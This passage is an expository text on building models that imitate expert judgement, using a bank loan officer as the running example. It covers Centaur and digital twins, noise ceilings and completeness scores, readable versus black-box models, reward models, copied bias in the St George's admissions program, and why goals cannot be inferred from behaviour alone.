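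Namazova and colleagues also found that Centaur didn't play like people in a game that Binz and colleagues had used for the same purpose. Binz and colleagues had reported average rewards of 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people, with similar amounts of exploration. Namazova and colleagues looked at how the share of best choices changed during the game and whether it depended on the number of rounds left. Centaur didn't properly reproduce either pattern. Both results can be correct, because a player can earn the same total in a different way. Centaur also did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test outside its training data, both at predicting people's choices and at playing. A bank could accept this weakness if it only wanted to know what Anna would say about the next applicant, but it couldn't safely use such a model to generate thousands of imaginary decisions by her.

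Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur under conditions that no human could cope with. According to a report in *Science*, which Kritik Bakis reposted as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and they could prompt it to respond in one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. The digit result matters to a builder because it shows how an imitation model can be accurate on familiar cases and absurd outside them.

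Other critics dispute that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory has to propose mechanisms and rule out some behaviour, whereas Centaur could probably learn to fit any data with some statistical regularity, even data in which memory improves over time. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues gave other language models a description of one of the experiments without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. As with Hoffman's weighted sums, a good fit reveals little about how people produce the behaviour.

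Binz has conceded part of this. When The New York Times (2025) put it to him that the field's goal is understanding, he agreed that Centaur did not yet provide a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and said he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. Orr and colleagues note that the published paper had already toned down the preprint's claim that Centaur was the first unified model of cognition. Live Science asked the Nature authors for comment on Liu and Ding's findings, but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Binz, Akata and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the Nature paper, have since tested Centaur on further tasks outside its training data in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). Centaur again predicted people better than an untuned model, by 0.28 standard deviations on average.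 This is good evidence that the training transfers to new tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from reading the task.

In their 2025 paper, Binz and colleagues used Centaur, an imitation model, to find what a readable model was missing. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. It suggested that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. A readable model based on this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the readable model missed. In all of them, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked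 it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered the readable model's score to 71.7. Anyone who uses this method should test the improved formula on new people, since it will have been designed to correct the old formula's mistakes.

### Copies of particular people

Centaur's main test was on new participants in general, but a bank that wants to imitate Anna needs a model that distinguishes her from her colleagues. Researchers have tried to do this by giving a language model a description of a person, or the person's answers to earlier questions, and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin.

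*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a data set of 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Digital twins built from it predicted individual answers with an accuracy of about 0.72. People don't always repeat their own answers two weeks later, so researchers divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. The result here is 0.88, which implies that participants matched their own earlier answers at a rate of about 0.82.

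But such figures can be high even if the twin captures nothing specific to the individual. Suppose everyone answers a question with a number between 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that always answers 70 is never more than 10 points out, yet its answers don't distinguish one person from another. To detect this, researchers need to measure the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also tend to give higher answers. They also need to compare the model's performance with and without the personal information.

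*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared digital twins given a person's full set of answers, which numbered in the hundreds, with twins given only demographic details, such as age. The first group scored 0.748 and the second 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random answers scored 0.629, so guessing achieves most of a score that looks like 75 per cent knowledge of a person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports accuracy and correlation separately for its twins on tests of reasoning errors. Separate reporting ought to be standard practice.

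A much larger test had a similar result. For their 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues expanded their collection to 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They began each transcript with a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model. It was also negligible in studies of how behaviour changes with age, where knowing a participant's age should have helped. One possible reason is that the transcript already contained the participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, which may reveal more than a questionnaire does.

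Averaging explains why twins drift towards stereotypes. If a model can't predict how a particular 50-year-old nurse differs from others, it will minimise its loss by predicting the average answer of 50-year-old nurses. Its answers can then match the population quite well on average while giving little information about her. To imitate Anna, the bank should train on her own loan decisions rather than her biography, and check that the resulting model predicts her held-out decisions better than one trained on all the officers together. If it doesn't, the bank should describe it as a model of a typical officer.

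The choice of language model also matters a little. Companies train chatbots in two stages, first to predict text and then to be helpful, correct or good at reasoning. Binz and colleagues found that the second stage made models worse at predicting people, by 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family of models the gap for instruction-following grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. A model trained to give correct answers will tend to make fewer of the mistakes that people make, and a builder who wants to know what Anna would say needs the model to reproduce her mistakes too.

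### What data the model needs

An imitation model usually needs far more decisions than the 525 used to build the first newborn model, and they have to cover the situations in which people will use it. The number needed for a single expert varies, so the bank can train its network on 500 of Anna's decisions, then 1,000, then all 2,000 except the test cases, and check whether the loss on held-out cases is still falling. If it is, more decisions would help. If the loss has levelled off while the model is still well short of the noise ceiling, the files probably lack something that Anna uses.

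Starting from a trained language model reduces the number of new examples needed, because the model can already process ordinary language and doesn't have to learn the meaning of words like "redundancy" from 2,000 loan files. Centaur doesn't show how few examples are enough, since it was trained on more than 10 million choices to cover 160 experiments. A digital twin needs no further training, only a person's answers included in the prompt, but the results so far suggest that answers to general questionnaires are the wrong ones to collect.

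The best reason to accept these demands is that experts use some information that doesn't fit into a short list of factors. An applicant's letter may explain that he missed three payments during a hospital stay and has since returned to work. Anna's formula can't use this unless someone reads the letter and turns it into a number. A language model can take the whole letter as input, and training on Anna's decisions adjusts how the letter's contents affect the model's answer. The builder has to make sure that the model responds to the hospital stay and not to the applicant's spelling.

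Imitation has a similar advantage with images. The newborn model relied on a doctor to read the brain ultrasound. A network trained on enough scans with doctors' verdicts could imitate that judgement too, but it would need the original scans, which a choice experiment with invented babies doesn't have. Psych-101 also lacks images, because it includes only experiments that researchers could write out in words, though Binz and colleagues want to add other kinds of data. To train such a network, a hospital would need to store what its doctors looked at as well as what they decided.

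## Measuring and reducing the accuracy cost of a readable model

An imitation model can learn patterns that a short formula misses, but those patterns may be rare or absent in a given job. Before the bank accepts an unreadable network, it should measure how much accuracy it would lose by using Anna's formula instead. If the loss matters, the builder may be able to recover some of it and keep the weights.

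To compare the two models fairly, the builder gives them the same factors, tunes them with equal effort and tests them on the same unseen applications. If only the network also reads the applicant's letter, the accuracy gap includes the value of the letter, which has nothing to do with readability. Unequal tuning is easier to miss. A builder who tries 50 versions of the network but only one weighted sum gives the network more chances to do well. The builder should try as many versions of the weighted sum, for example with a curve for debt share or an extra term for applicants who have both heavy debts and a new job. The builder then picks the best version of each model on a validation set and scores those two once on the test set.

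A small difference in accuracy between two models is often due to chance. Suppose the network agrees with Anna on 344 of 400 test applications and the formula on 336, or 86 against 84 per cent. Both models answer yes or no, so when they disagree, exactly one of them matches her. If they disagree on 40 applications, the network matches her on 24 and the formula on 16. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

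Agreement with Anna and success at predicting repayment need separate tests. If the network matches her decisions more often than the formula does only because it has learned to reproduce her dislike of people who change jobs, it may predict repayment no better.

### The highest score a model could get

Anna's inconsistency limits how often any model can agree with her. Suppose that for each kind of application she gives her usual answer 90 per cent of the time and departs from it at random. If she judges the same application twice, she gives the usual answer both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the unusual one both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. She therefore agrees with herself on 82 per cent of repeats. A model that always gives her usual answer matches her 90 per cent of the time. This is the noise ceiling, because no model can predict her random departures from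 the file.

Her self-agreement is therefore not the ceiling, although people often treat it as one. Dividing accuracy by self-agreement, as researchers do for digital twins, would give the best possible model of Anna a score of 110 per cent. For yes-or-no answers, the builder can convert self-agreement a into a ceiling:

ceiling = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.82, this gives 0.9. The formula assumes that all applications are equally hard, and it gives too high a ceiling when they are not. If half of Anna's applications are obvious and she decides the rest as if by coin toss, she agrees with herself 75 per cent of the time and the true ceiling is also 75 per cent, but the formula gives 85 per cent. Asking her to judge a few dozen applications several times each would show which ones she wavers on. The repeats should be weeks apart so that she doesn't remember her earlier answers.

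Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned the idea of a ceiling into a score for models. Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that a model captures:

completeness = (error of guessing − error of the model) / (error of guessing − error of the best possible model)

Suppose guessing gets 30 per cent of cases wrong, the readable model 20 per cent and the best possible model 18 per cent. The readable model's completeness is (30 − 20) / (30 − 18), or 83 per cent. Measured against a model that never errs, it would be only 33 per cent, and a builder might waste months seeking further improvement that is mostly impossible.

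Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the lowest possible error with a lookup table. For each distinct case, the table predicts the average of people's answers to that case in the training data, or the most common answer if the answers are categories. They tested it on data from 179 Swiss students, who had each stated the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. Predicting the lottery's average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, with one parameter for attitude to risk, lowered the error only to 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory, whose four parameters allow people to treat gains and losses differently and to distort probabilities, lowered it to 67.38. The lookup table had an error of 65.58, so prospect theory was 95 per cent complete, meaning that it achieved 95 per cent of the possible reduction in error, while expected utility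 theory was 11 per cent complete. Another formula with the same inputs could do little better than prospect theory. To improve predictions much further, a builder would need information about the individual student, such as how that student had valued other lotteries.

A model's completeness score depends on which cases people face. In one set of simple games, a model of how people reason about their opponents was 68 per cent complete, but it was 97 per cent complete in games where one move was clearly the best reply to a random opponent. A bank should therefore measure completeness on the mix of applications it receives.

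A high completeness score may also mean only that the model is flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a second measure, restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that restrictiveness is calculated by fitting the model to invented data sets and measuring how closely it can match them. Restrictiveness matters most to someone testing a theory of behaviour. A bank that only wants predictions is mostly protected by testing the model on unseen applications.

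The lookup table needs many answers to each identical case. A choice experiment can provide them, but Anna's files can't, since hardly any two applicants have the same income, debt share and tenure. The builder can use the most accurate flexible model instead, but if a better one exists, the formula's completeness will come out too high. The builder has to measure both errors in the calculation on unseen data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that this means cross-validating the best possible error as well as the model's, by repeatedly fitting on one part of the data and testing on another.

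### Predicting outcomes from a table of factors

Readable models often predict outcomes almost as well as the best black boxes. In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) tested a recipe that a hospital or court could follow without a statistician: select up to five factors, fit a logistic regression to them, and round the weights to whole numbers from −3 to 3. They compared these simple rules with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 21 public data sets that included credit applications and tumour samples. On average, the simple rules had an 87 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, compared with 92 per cent for the random forests and 50 per cent for guessing.

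The forests and an ordinary logistic regression both had every factor in each data set, 20 on average, but the regression did no better than the five-factor rules. Most of the five-point gap therefore seems to come from curved relationships and combinations of factors that a weighted sum can't express, and little of it from leaving out factors or rounding the weights.

In their 22nd domain, pretrial release, Jung and colleagues found almost no performance gap between a two-factor rule and random forests that used all 64 available factors. They analysed 165,000 cases in which American judges had decided whether to release a defendant before trial or set bail. Their five-factor rule for predicting missed court dates gave points for unstable housing and for the type of defence lawyer, which a court might find hard to justify. After talking to the prosecutor's office, they kept only age and past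 missed dates. A defendant gets 3 points if aged 18 to 20, 2 if aged 21 to 30, 1 if aged 31 to 50 and none if older, plus 2 points for one missed date or 3 for two or more. Under the rule, defendants with fewer than 3.5 points are released, so a 40-year-old who has missed one date is released but a 25-year-old with the same record isn't.

Jung and colleagues estimated that the rule would release 79 per cent of defendants, compared with the 69 per cent the judges released, and slightly lower the share who missed a court date, from 13.3 to 13.0 per cent. Part of this estimate comes from a model, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. However, the estimated share who would miss a court date stayed between about 12 and 14 per cent even for judges who agreed with the rule in nearly 80 per cent of cases, for whom the estimate is based mostly on real outcomes.

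More recent comparisons cover additive models, which add up one curve per factor. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), these models stay competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets, but lose accuracy where the effect of a factor depends on several others at once. Boosted trees, which are built one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, are usually the strongest alternative on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its readable neural network beat the standard readable models on nearly all its data sets. The network was slightly less accurate than XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on four data sets and equally accurate on two.

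In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents invent hundreds of readable models, then ranked these by accuracy alongside 16 existing models on 65 data sets. On a scale where 0 is the best rank and 1 the worst, the best existing model was TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables, at 0.16. The most readable existing models, including plain linear regression, scored 0.60 to 0.82. One of the new models, a variant of an additive model, reached 0.19. Ranks don't show how large the differences in error were, and each data set had at most 1,000 cases, which limits what a flexible model can learn. Singh and colleagues also measured readability by how well GPT-4o answered questions about a printout of the model, which a loan officer might still find hard to understand.

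### Predicting people's choices

For judgements and choices, how much accuracy a readable model loses depends heavily on how many examples there are to learn from. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a series of studies that predicted how often people would choose one gamble over another. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists mostly beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory.

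Even then, a model that mixed the classic theories did as well as the unconstrained network and needed far less data to do so. When the builder has only a few hundred cases, a formula's assumptions may be an advantage because they stand in for the missing examples.

A more accurate model can also make absurd predictions. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Mode Choice Analysis*, by Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo, used a 1998 Swiss survey in which people chose between train, car and a proposed service called Swissmetro. A neural network correctly predicted 69.2 per cent of unseen choices, and a logit model 66.2 per cent. But once the train fare passed about 150 francs, the network predicted that raising it further would make fewer people drive. The logit model could not make this mistake because its weights for cost were negative.

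Haj Yahia and colleagues retrained the network with a penalty for responses in the wrong direction. Its accuracy fell to 67.1 per cent, and it still broke one of their 18 conditions. A more structured network met all 18 but was only 65.6 per cent accurate, slightly below the logit model. Requiring sensible responses therefore removed most of the network's three-point lead. A transport planner who wants to know what happens when fares rise should probably use the logit model, but a bank that only wants to predict what Anna would say about ordinary applicants has less reason to do so.

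Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022), in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, argue more broadly that complex algorithms don't consistently beat simple rules at predicting human behaviour. They criticise a forecast that gave Donald Trump a 28.6 per cent chance of winning the 2016 election, but this example is weak. Events with that probability happen more than one time in four, so his victory is little evidence against the forecast.

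They do not extend the argument to images and speech, where they accept that deep learning works. Jung and colleagues likewise left out tasks that supplied images as pixel values. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, writes that models can be readable without losing accuracy on tables, unlike on images or language. Images are difficult because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so its weight is neither useful nor informative. Rudin and colleagues disagree, claiming in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks.

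The two sides may partly mean different things by a readable model, since some system has to turn the pixels into something a person can name. The bank could use a language model to turn an applicant's letter into a few factors, such as whether a temporary illness caused the missed payments, and put those into Anna's formula. An officer can check each factor against the letter, even though she can't see how the language model extracted it. To measure how much accuracy this method loses, the bank would compare it with a network that reads the whole letter and answers directly.

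### Adding a learned remainder

If a fair comparison does show a gap, the builder can keep the formula and add a network's output to its score:

V = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + r(z)

Here r(z) is the learned remainder, which the network computes from inputs z. Training fits the weights and the network together by minimising the usual loss. *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (2018) added such a term to logit models and reported better results than the plain logit or earlier hybrids.

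Haj Yahia and colleagues warn that an unbounded remainder may dominate the formula. Suppose Anna's true response to debt is −0.06 per percentage point, and the network also receives the debt share as an input. The formula could show a weight of −0.03 while the network supplied the other −0.03, or it could show +0.02 while the network supplied −0.08. Both versions make identical predictions, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. With the second, the user may conclude that debt helps an applicant when the program in fact penalises him for it.

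The builder can withhold from the network any factor that the formula uses, although Haj Yahia and colleagues point out that dividing the factors is subjective. A network that is given the applicant's occupation can still estimate his income and take over part of income's weight. It is safer to fit the formula first, fix its weights, and train the network only on what is left over. The builder can also cap the remainder, say at 0.5 in either direction. Without a cap, an applicant who scores −1 on the formula might get +1.3 from the network, for a total of 0.3 and a 57 per cent chance of approval. The officer would then see a list of reasons for refusing beside a recommendation to approve. With the cap, the applicant's score can't rise above −0.5, and the formula decides every case that is further than 0.5 from the borderline. Whatever the cap, the screen should show the remainder as a separate,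 unexplained amount.

*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) describes a similar design in which users who won't accept anything unreadable can ignore the black-box part and use only the readable part. It reports that on some data sets the combined model had a lower error than a well-known additive model, and that the readable part contributed more to its predictions. Anyone who plans to use the readable part alone should test it that way first, because weights fitted alongside a network may work poorly without it.

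A decision tree can sometimes replace the remainder and stay readable. Brathwaite, Vij and Walker (2017), in *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics*, combined a tree with logit models to predict who would cycle in the San Francisco Bay Area. The tree lets the weights differ between kinds of traveller and trip. The combined model fitted much better than one logit model for everyone, and it showed diminishing returns from investment in bicycle lanes. Its forecasts for places with many bicycle lanes matched the actual shares of cyclists in Davis, California, and in the Netherlands, while the plain logit model's forecasts were too high. In the Swiss survey, however, the flexible model went wrong at unusual fares, so neither kind of model is reliable outside the conditions covered by its data.

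### Finding the terms a formula lacks

A builder can also use a network to improve the formula, then leave the network out of the final system. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) did this with about 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable crash. Each dilemma was a choice between two groups of pedestrians, which could include children, doctors, criminals and pets. Some were crossing illegally.

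The readable model gave every type of character a value, added up the values on each side, and subtracted penalties if saving a side meant swerving or if its members were crossing illegally. It had 22 parameters and predicted 75.6 per cent of unseen choices. A neural network with more than 3,000 parameters predicted 76.8 per cent.

The obvious way to improve the readable model is to look at the dilemmas where it disagrees most with the data. With so many dilemmas, though, the largest disagreements tend to be freaks. Let f be the true share of people who would make a given choice, g the readable model's prediction and y the share in the data, which differs from f by random noise with variance σ². On average,

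(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

so a large gap may come from the model's error or from the noise. In the dilemma with the largest gap, 99.4 per cent of 649 people had apparently let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The readable model had predicted 11.5 per cent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of people had sacrificed the humans, so the odd result was almost certainly an error in the data, and a builder who tried to explain it would have made the model worse.

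Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the dilemmas where the readable model disagreed most with the network, which had smoothed out much of the noise. In these dilemmas, a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. The readable model predicted that most people would kill the human, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal, but most people had saved the human. The researchers added a rule that humans come before animals, along with similar rules for contrasts such as old against young. They then refitted the model and compared it with the network again. After four rounds, its accuracy reached 76.8 per cent, matching the network's.

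The final model also has terms for combinations of circumstances, such as a car heading towards people who are crossing illegally when the alternative is to hit animals. Each term is understandable, but the model as a whole is harder to understand than the one with 22 parameters, and accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points. If a coin toss is the naive guess and the network is the best possible model, the original formula was already 96 per cent complete. A lookup table reached 80.4 per cent accuracy, and using it as the best possible model instead would lower the formula's completeness to 84 per cent. But Agrawal and colleagues scored the table on the same answers they had used to build it, so its score overstates what any model could achieve.

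They tested three of the patterns they had found in new experiments. When people had to choose between a human and a dog, for instance, they saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans. Such tests matter because anyone who searches a large data set for patterns will always find some. A person also has to judge which patterns are worth adding. Automatic methods can propose candidates, and *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models to choose combinations of factors. But a program can't decide whether the bank would be willing to defend a term to an applicant.

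Binz and colleagues used the same approach when they compared a readable model with Centaur. It works only if the network is more accurate than the formula. On small samples of the Moral Machine data, the readable models were more accurate than the network. If the same happens with Anna's 2,000 decisions, the bank can't use the network to improve the formula and can stop there.

### A decision tree for loans

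In *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, Gadzinski and Castello (2022) tried a related method on 4,445 short-term loans in the United Kingdom, of which borrowers had repaid 71 per cent. They began with a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of questions that each have at least one answer that settles the case. The first question was whether the applicant had been in their current job for more than five years. A yes led to approval, and a no led to further questions about matters such as past defaults and savings.

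Gadzinski and Castello then trained ten neural networks on the five factors in the tree and plotted how the predicted risk changed with each factor and with pairs of factors. The plots suggested that a fixed job was no advantage to an applicant without savings, and that a past default mattered a lot for people with around five years in the job. They then swapped the order of two questions in the tree and added two conditions. Applicants with five to ten years in the job now also needed a clean record, and those with a fixed job needed some savings.

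The table gives average results on unseen loans over 100 random splits of the data, as percentages.

| Model | Factors | Correct overall | Repayers approved | Defaulters refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 5 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 63.5 |
| Tree after the changes | 5 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 41.9 |
| Neural networks | 5 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 45.7 |
| Random forest | 5 | 77.3 | 94.4 | 33.0 |
| Logistic regression | 5 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 43.0 |
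| Neural networks | 13 | 78.8 | 89.4 | 52.5 |
| Logistic regression | 13 | 79.1 | 91.5 | 47.0 |

The changes raised the tree's accuracy by four points, mostly by making it more lenient. Of 1,000 such applicants, 710 would repay and 290 would default. The new tree approves about 100 more of those who would repay than the original does, and about 63 more of those who would default. A lender that loses more than 1.6 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would do better with the original. Overall accuracy does not reflect this, and it is a poor guide here because a lender who approved everyone would be right 71 per cent of the time.

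The last row is the most awkward for the whole exercise. Plain logistic regression, which is as readable as Anna's formula, had the highest overall accuracy with five factors and with 13. The differences between the best models were too small to be statistically significant, but there is no sign here that readability cost anything. The original tree was less accurate because it was a tree with five questions, and the builder could have fixed that by fitting a weighted sum. (As at Anna's bank, the records cover only people who received a loan.)

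### Reward models

Developers of language models face the same choice between one opaque score and several readable ones. They often train a language model to give answers that people prefer, and since people can't compare millions of answers, a second model learns to do it for them. This reward model is an imitation model whose experts are the people who compared sample answers. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

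P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A logit model predicts which of two answers people will prefer from the difference between their scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that people prefer A is 69 per cent. Training minimises the average of −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the answer people actually preferred. Adding ten to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The scores also don't show whether people preferred A because it was correct or because it was long and polite.

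A developer can make the score more readable by splitting it into named criteria:

r = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × clarity

People can read these weights and argue about them, much as the doctors in Groningen could argue about how much the parents' wishes should count. But unlike an applicant's debt share, which an officer can look up, the "correctness" in this formula is usually the output of another language model. If the developer learns all three scores from overall preferences and names them afterwards, the names may mean very little, because part of one score can move into another without changing the total. It is better to have people rate each criterion separately and train each score on its own ratings.

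Another option is a rubric, a written marking scheme that a language model applies. Singh and colleagues used one to test whether their new models helped AI agents to analyse data. GPT-4o compared each agent's analysis with one by human experts and marked it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. Agents with the new models scored 8 to 73 per cent higher than agents with standard tools. How far those gains reflect better analysis depends on how GPT-4o applied the three criteria. A rubric is easier to check if it lists specific points for each question, such as whether a medical answer warns that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy.

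The developer can test whether a criterion measures what its name suggests by changing one thing in an answer and seeing which scores change. Replacing a correct date with a false one should lower the correctness score but not affect the clarity score. Padding an answer with repetition shouldn't raise the completeness score. If all three scores rise and fall together whatever the change, they are measuring the same thing.

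The developer tests accuracy in the same way as for Anna's formula, by comparing the split score with a single opaque one on the same unseen pairs and having people judge some pairs twice to estimate the ceiling on accuracy. Suppose guessing gets 50 per cent of the pairs wrong, the split score 32 per cent and the single score 30 per cent. If the single score is the best available, the split score is 90 per cent complete. The developer could try to recover the rest by adding a fourth, unnamed score, but would then have to track how often that score determined which answer won.

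## What matching an expert's behaviour leaves out

Even a model that agreed with Anna on every test application could pass on her prejudices, reproduce her mistakes as if she had intended them, or start making bad decisions as soon as the bank's applicants changed. The test would not reveal these problems, because it only compares the model's answers with hers on the kinds of cases she has already seen. Readable weights help more with some of these problems than with others.

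### Copied bias

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London received at least 2,000 applications a year for about 150 places. Selectors read the forms and rejected roughly three-quarters of the applicants without an interview. About 70 per cent of those they interviewed got an offer, so the first reading mattered most. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of the selectors, studied how he and his colleagues chose whom to interview and wrote a program to mimic their choices. He wanted to save time and remove the selectors' inconsistencies.

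Franglen kept adjusting the program until its gradings closely matched the selectors'. *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), gives a correlation of 90 to 95 per cent between the two by 1979. IEEE Spectrum describes the same figure as the share of gradings on which the two agreed. That is a different measure, since two sets of marks can correlate at 0.9 even if no mark is the same. The match convinced the school, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

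The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. When some staff noticed rules of this kind in an internal review, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission chose not to serve a formal notice. The school tried to contact the people affected and offered three of them places. A minister confirmed in a written answer, in UK Parliament's *st georges medical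 school*, that the school had accepted the allegations as proven and revised its admissions procedures.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the selectors' own. Franglen's test could not have exposed this bias, because it judged the program by its agreement with the selectors. Sixty applicants are about 3 per cent of a year's total, and a program that treated them fairly would have matched the selectors slightly less well.

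The explicit weights helped to prove the case. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught only because it had written its bias into a program, which gave the commission concrete evidence. Investigators who looked only at the make-up of the student body would have suspected other schools, since 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School.

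But the deductions had been in the program for years before anyone outside the school heard of them. Many of the staff did not know what it contained, and the commission criticised those who did for failing to report the bias. A parametric model therefore copies an expert's bias as readily as an imitation model does. Its advantage is that anyone who inspects it can see the bias, provided the bias has its own term. Anna's formula has no term for gender, but it could still disadvantage women if more women than men had returned from a career break and so had fewer years in their current job.

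A neural network trained on the same forms could have learned to penalise foreign surnames without anyone writing a rule. An auditor could detect this by submitting pairs of forms that differed only in the surname, but the auditor would first have to suspect that surnames mattered. With a list of points, the auditor could find the penalty by reading the list.

### Aims and mistakes

Suppose Anna marks down people who often change jobs. She may simply not want the bank to lend to them, or she may want the bank to get its money back and overestimate how often they default. A program that only has to predict her answers doesn't need to distinguish between these reasons. But if the bank wants the program to serve her aims better than she does, the program should keep the penalty in the first case and remove it in the second.

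Her decisions alone can't settle the matter, however many of them the bank collects. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a goal R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a goal into decisions. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of her biases. If π stands for everything she would do in every situation, a pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour when

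p(R) = π

Many very different pairs of planner and goal meet this condition. In the table, g is a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate value. R_π is a goal that gives 1 to whatever Anna would do and 0 to everything else. A minus sign in front of a goal reverses the sign of all its values. A minus sign in front of a planner means that it treats any goal as the original planner would treat the negative of that goal.

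| Pair | What Anna is after | How she goes about it |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Loans that people repay | Sensibly, but she overestimates the risk from job changers |
| (−p, −R) | Loans that people don't repay | She works against her own goal, and fails at it in just the way that she succeeds in the first row |
| (g, R_π) | Making exactly the decisions she makes | Perfectly |
| (−g, −R_π) | Avoiding exactly the decisions she makes | As badly as possible |
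| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | She makes the same decisions whatever her goal |

The second row gives π because −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. The others are just as easy to check. All five pairs predict the same answer to every application. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows π completely, so further observation can't help tell the pairs apart.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last three rows or distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Given a program for any compatible pair, including the true one, a few extra instructions can apply its planner to its goal to get π, then build any of those rows from π. The shortest program for each of those rows is therefore never much longer than that of the simplest compatible pair. Reversing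 both signs also takes only a few instructions, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

The true pair is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment that they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people would need to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the whole result assumes a programming language in which the small operations really are short. (Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character.)

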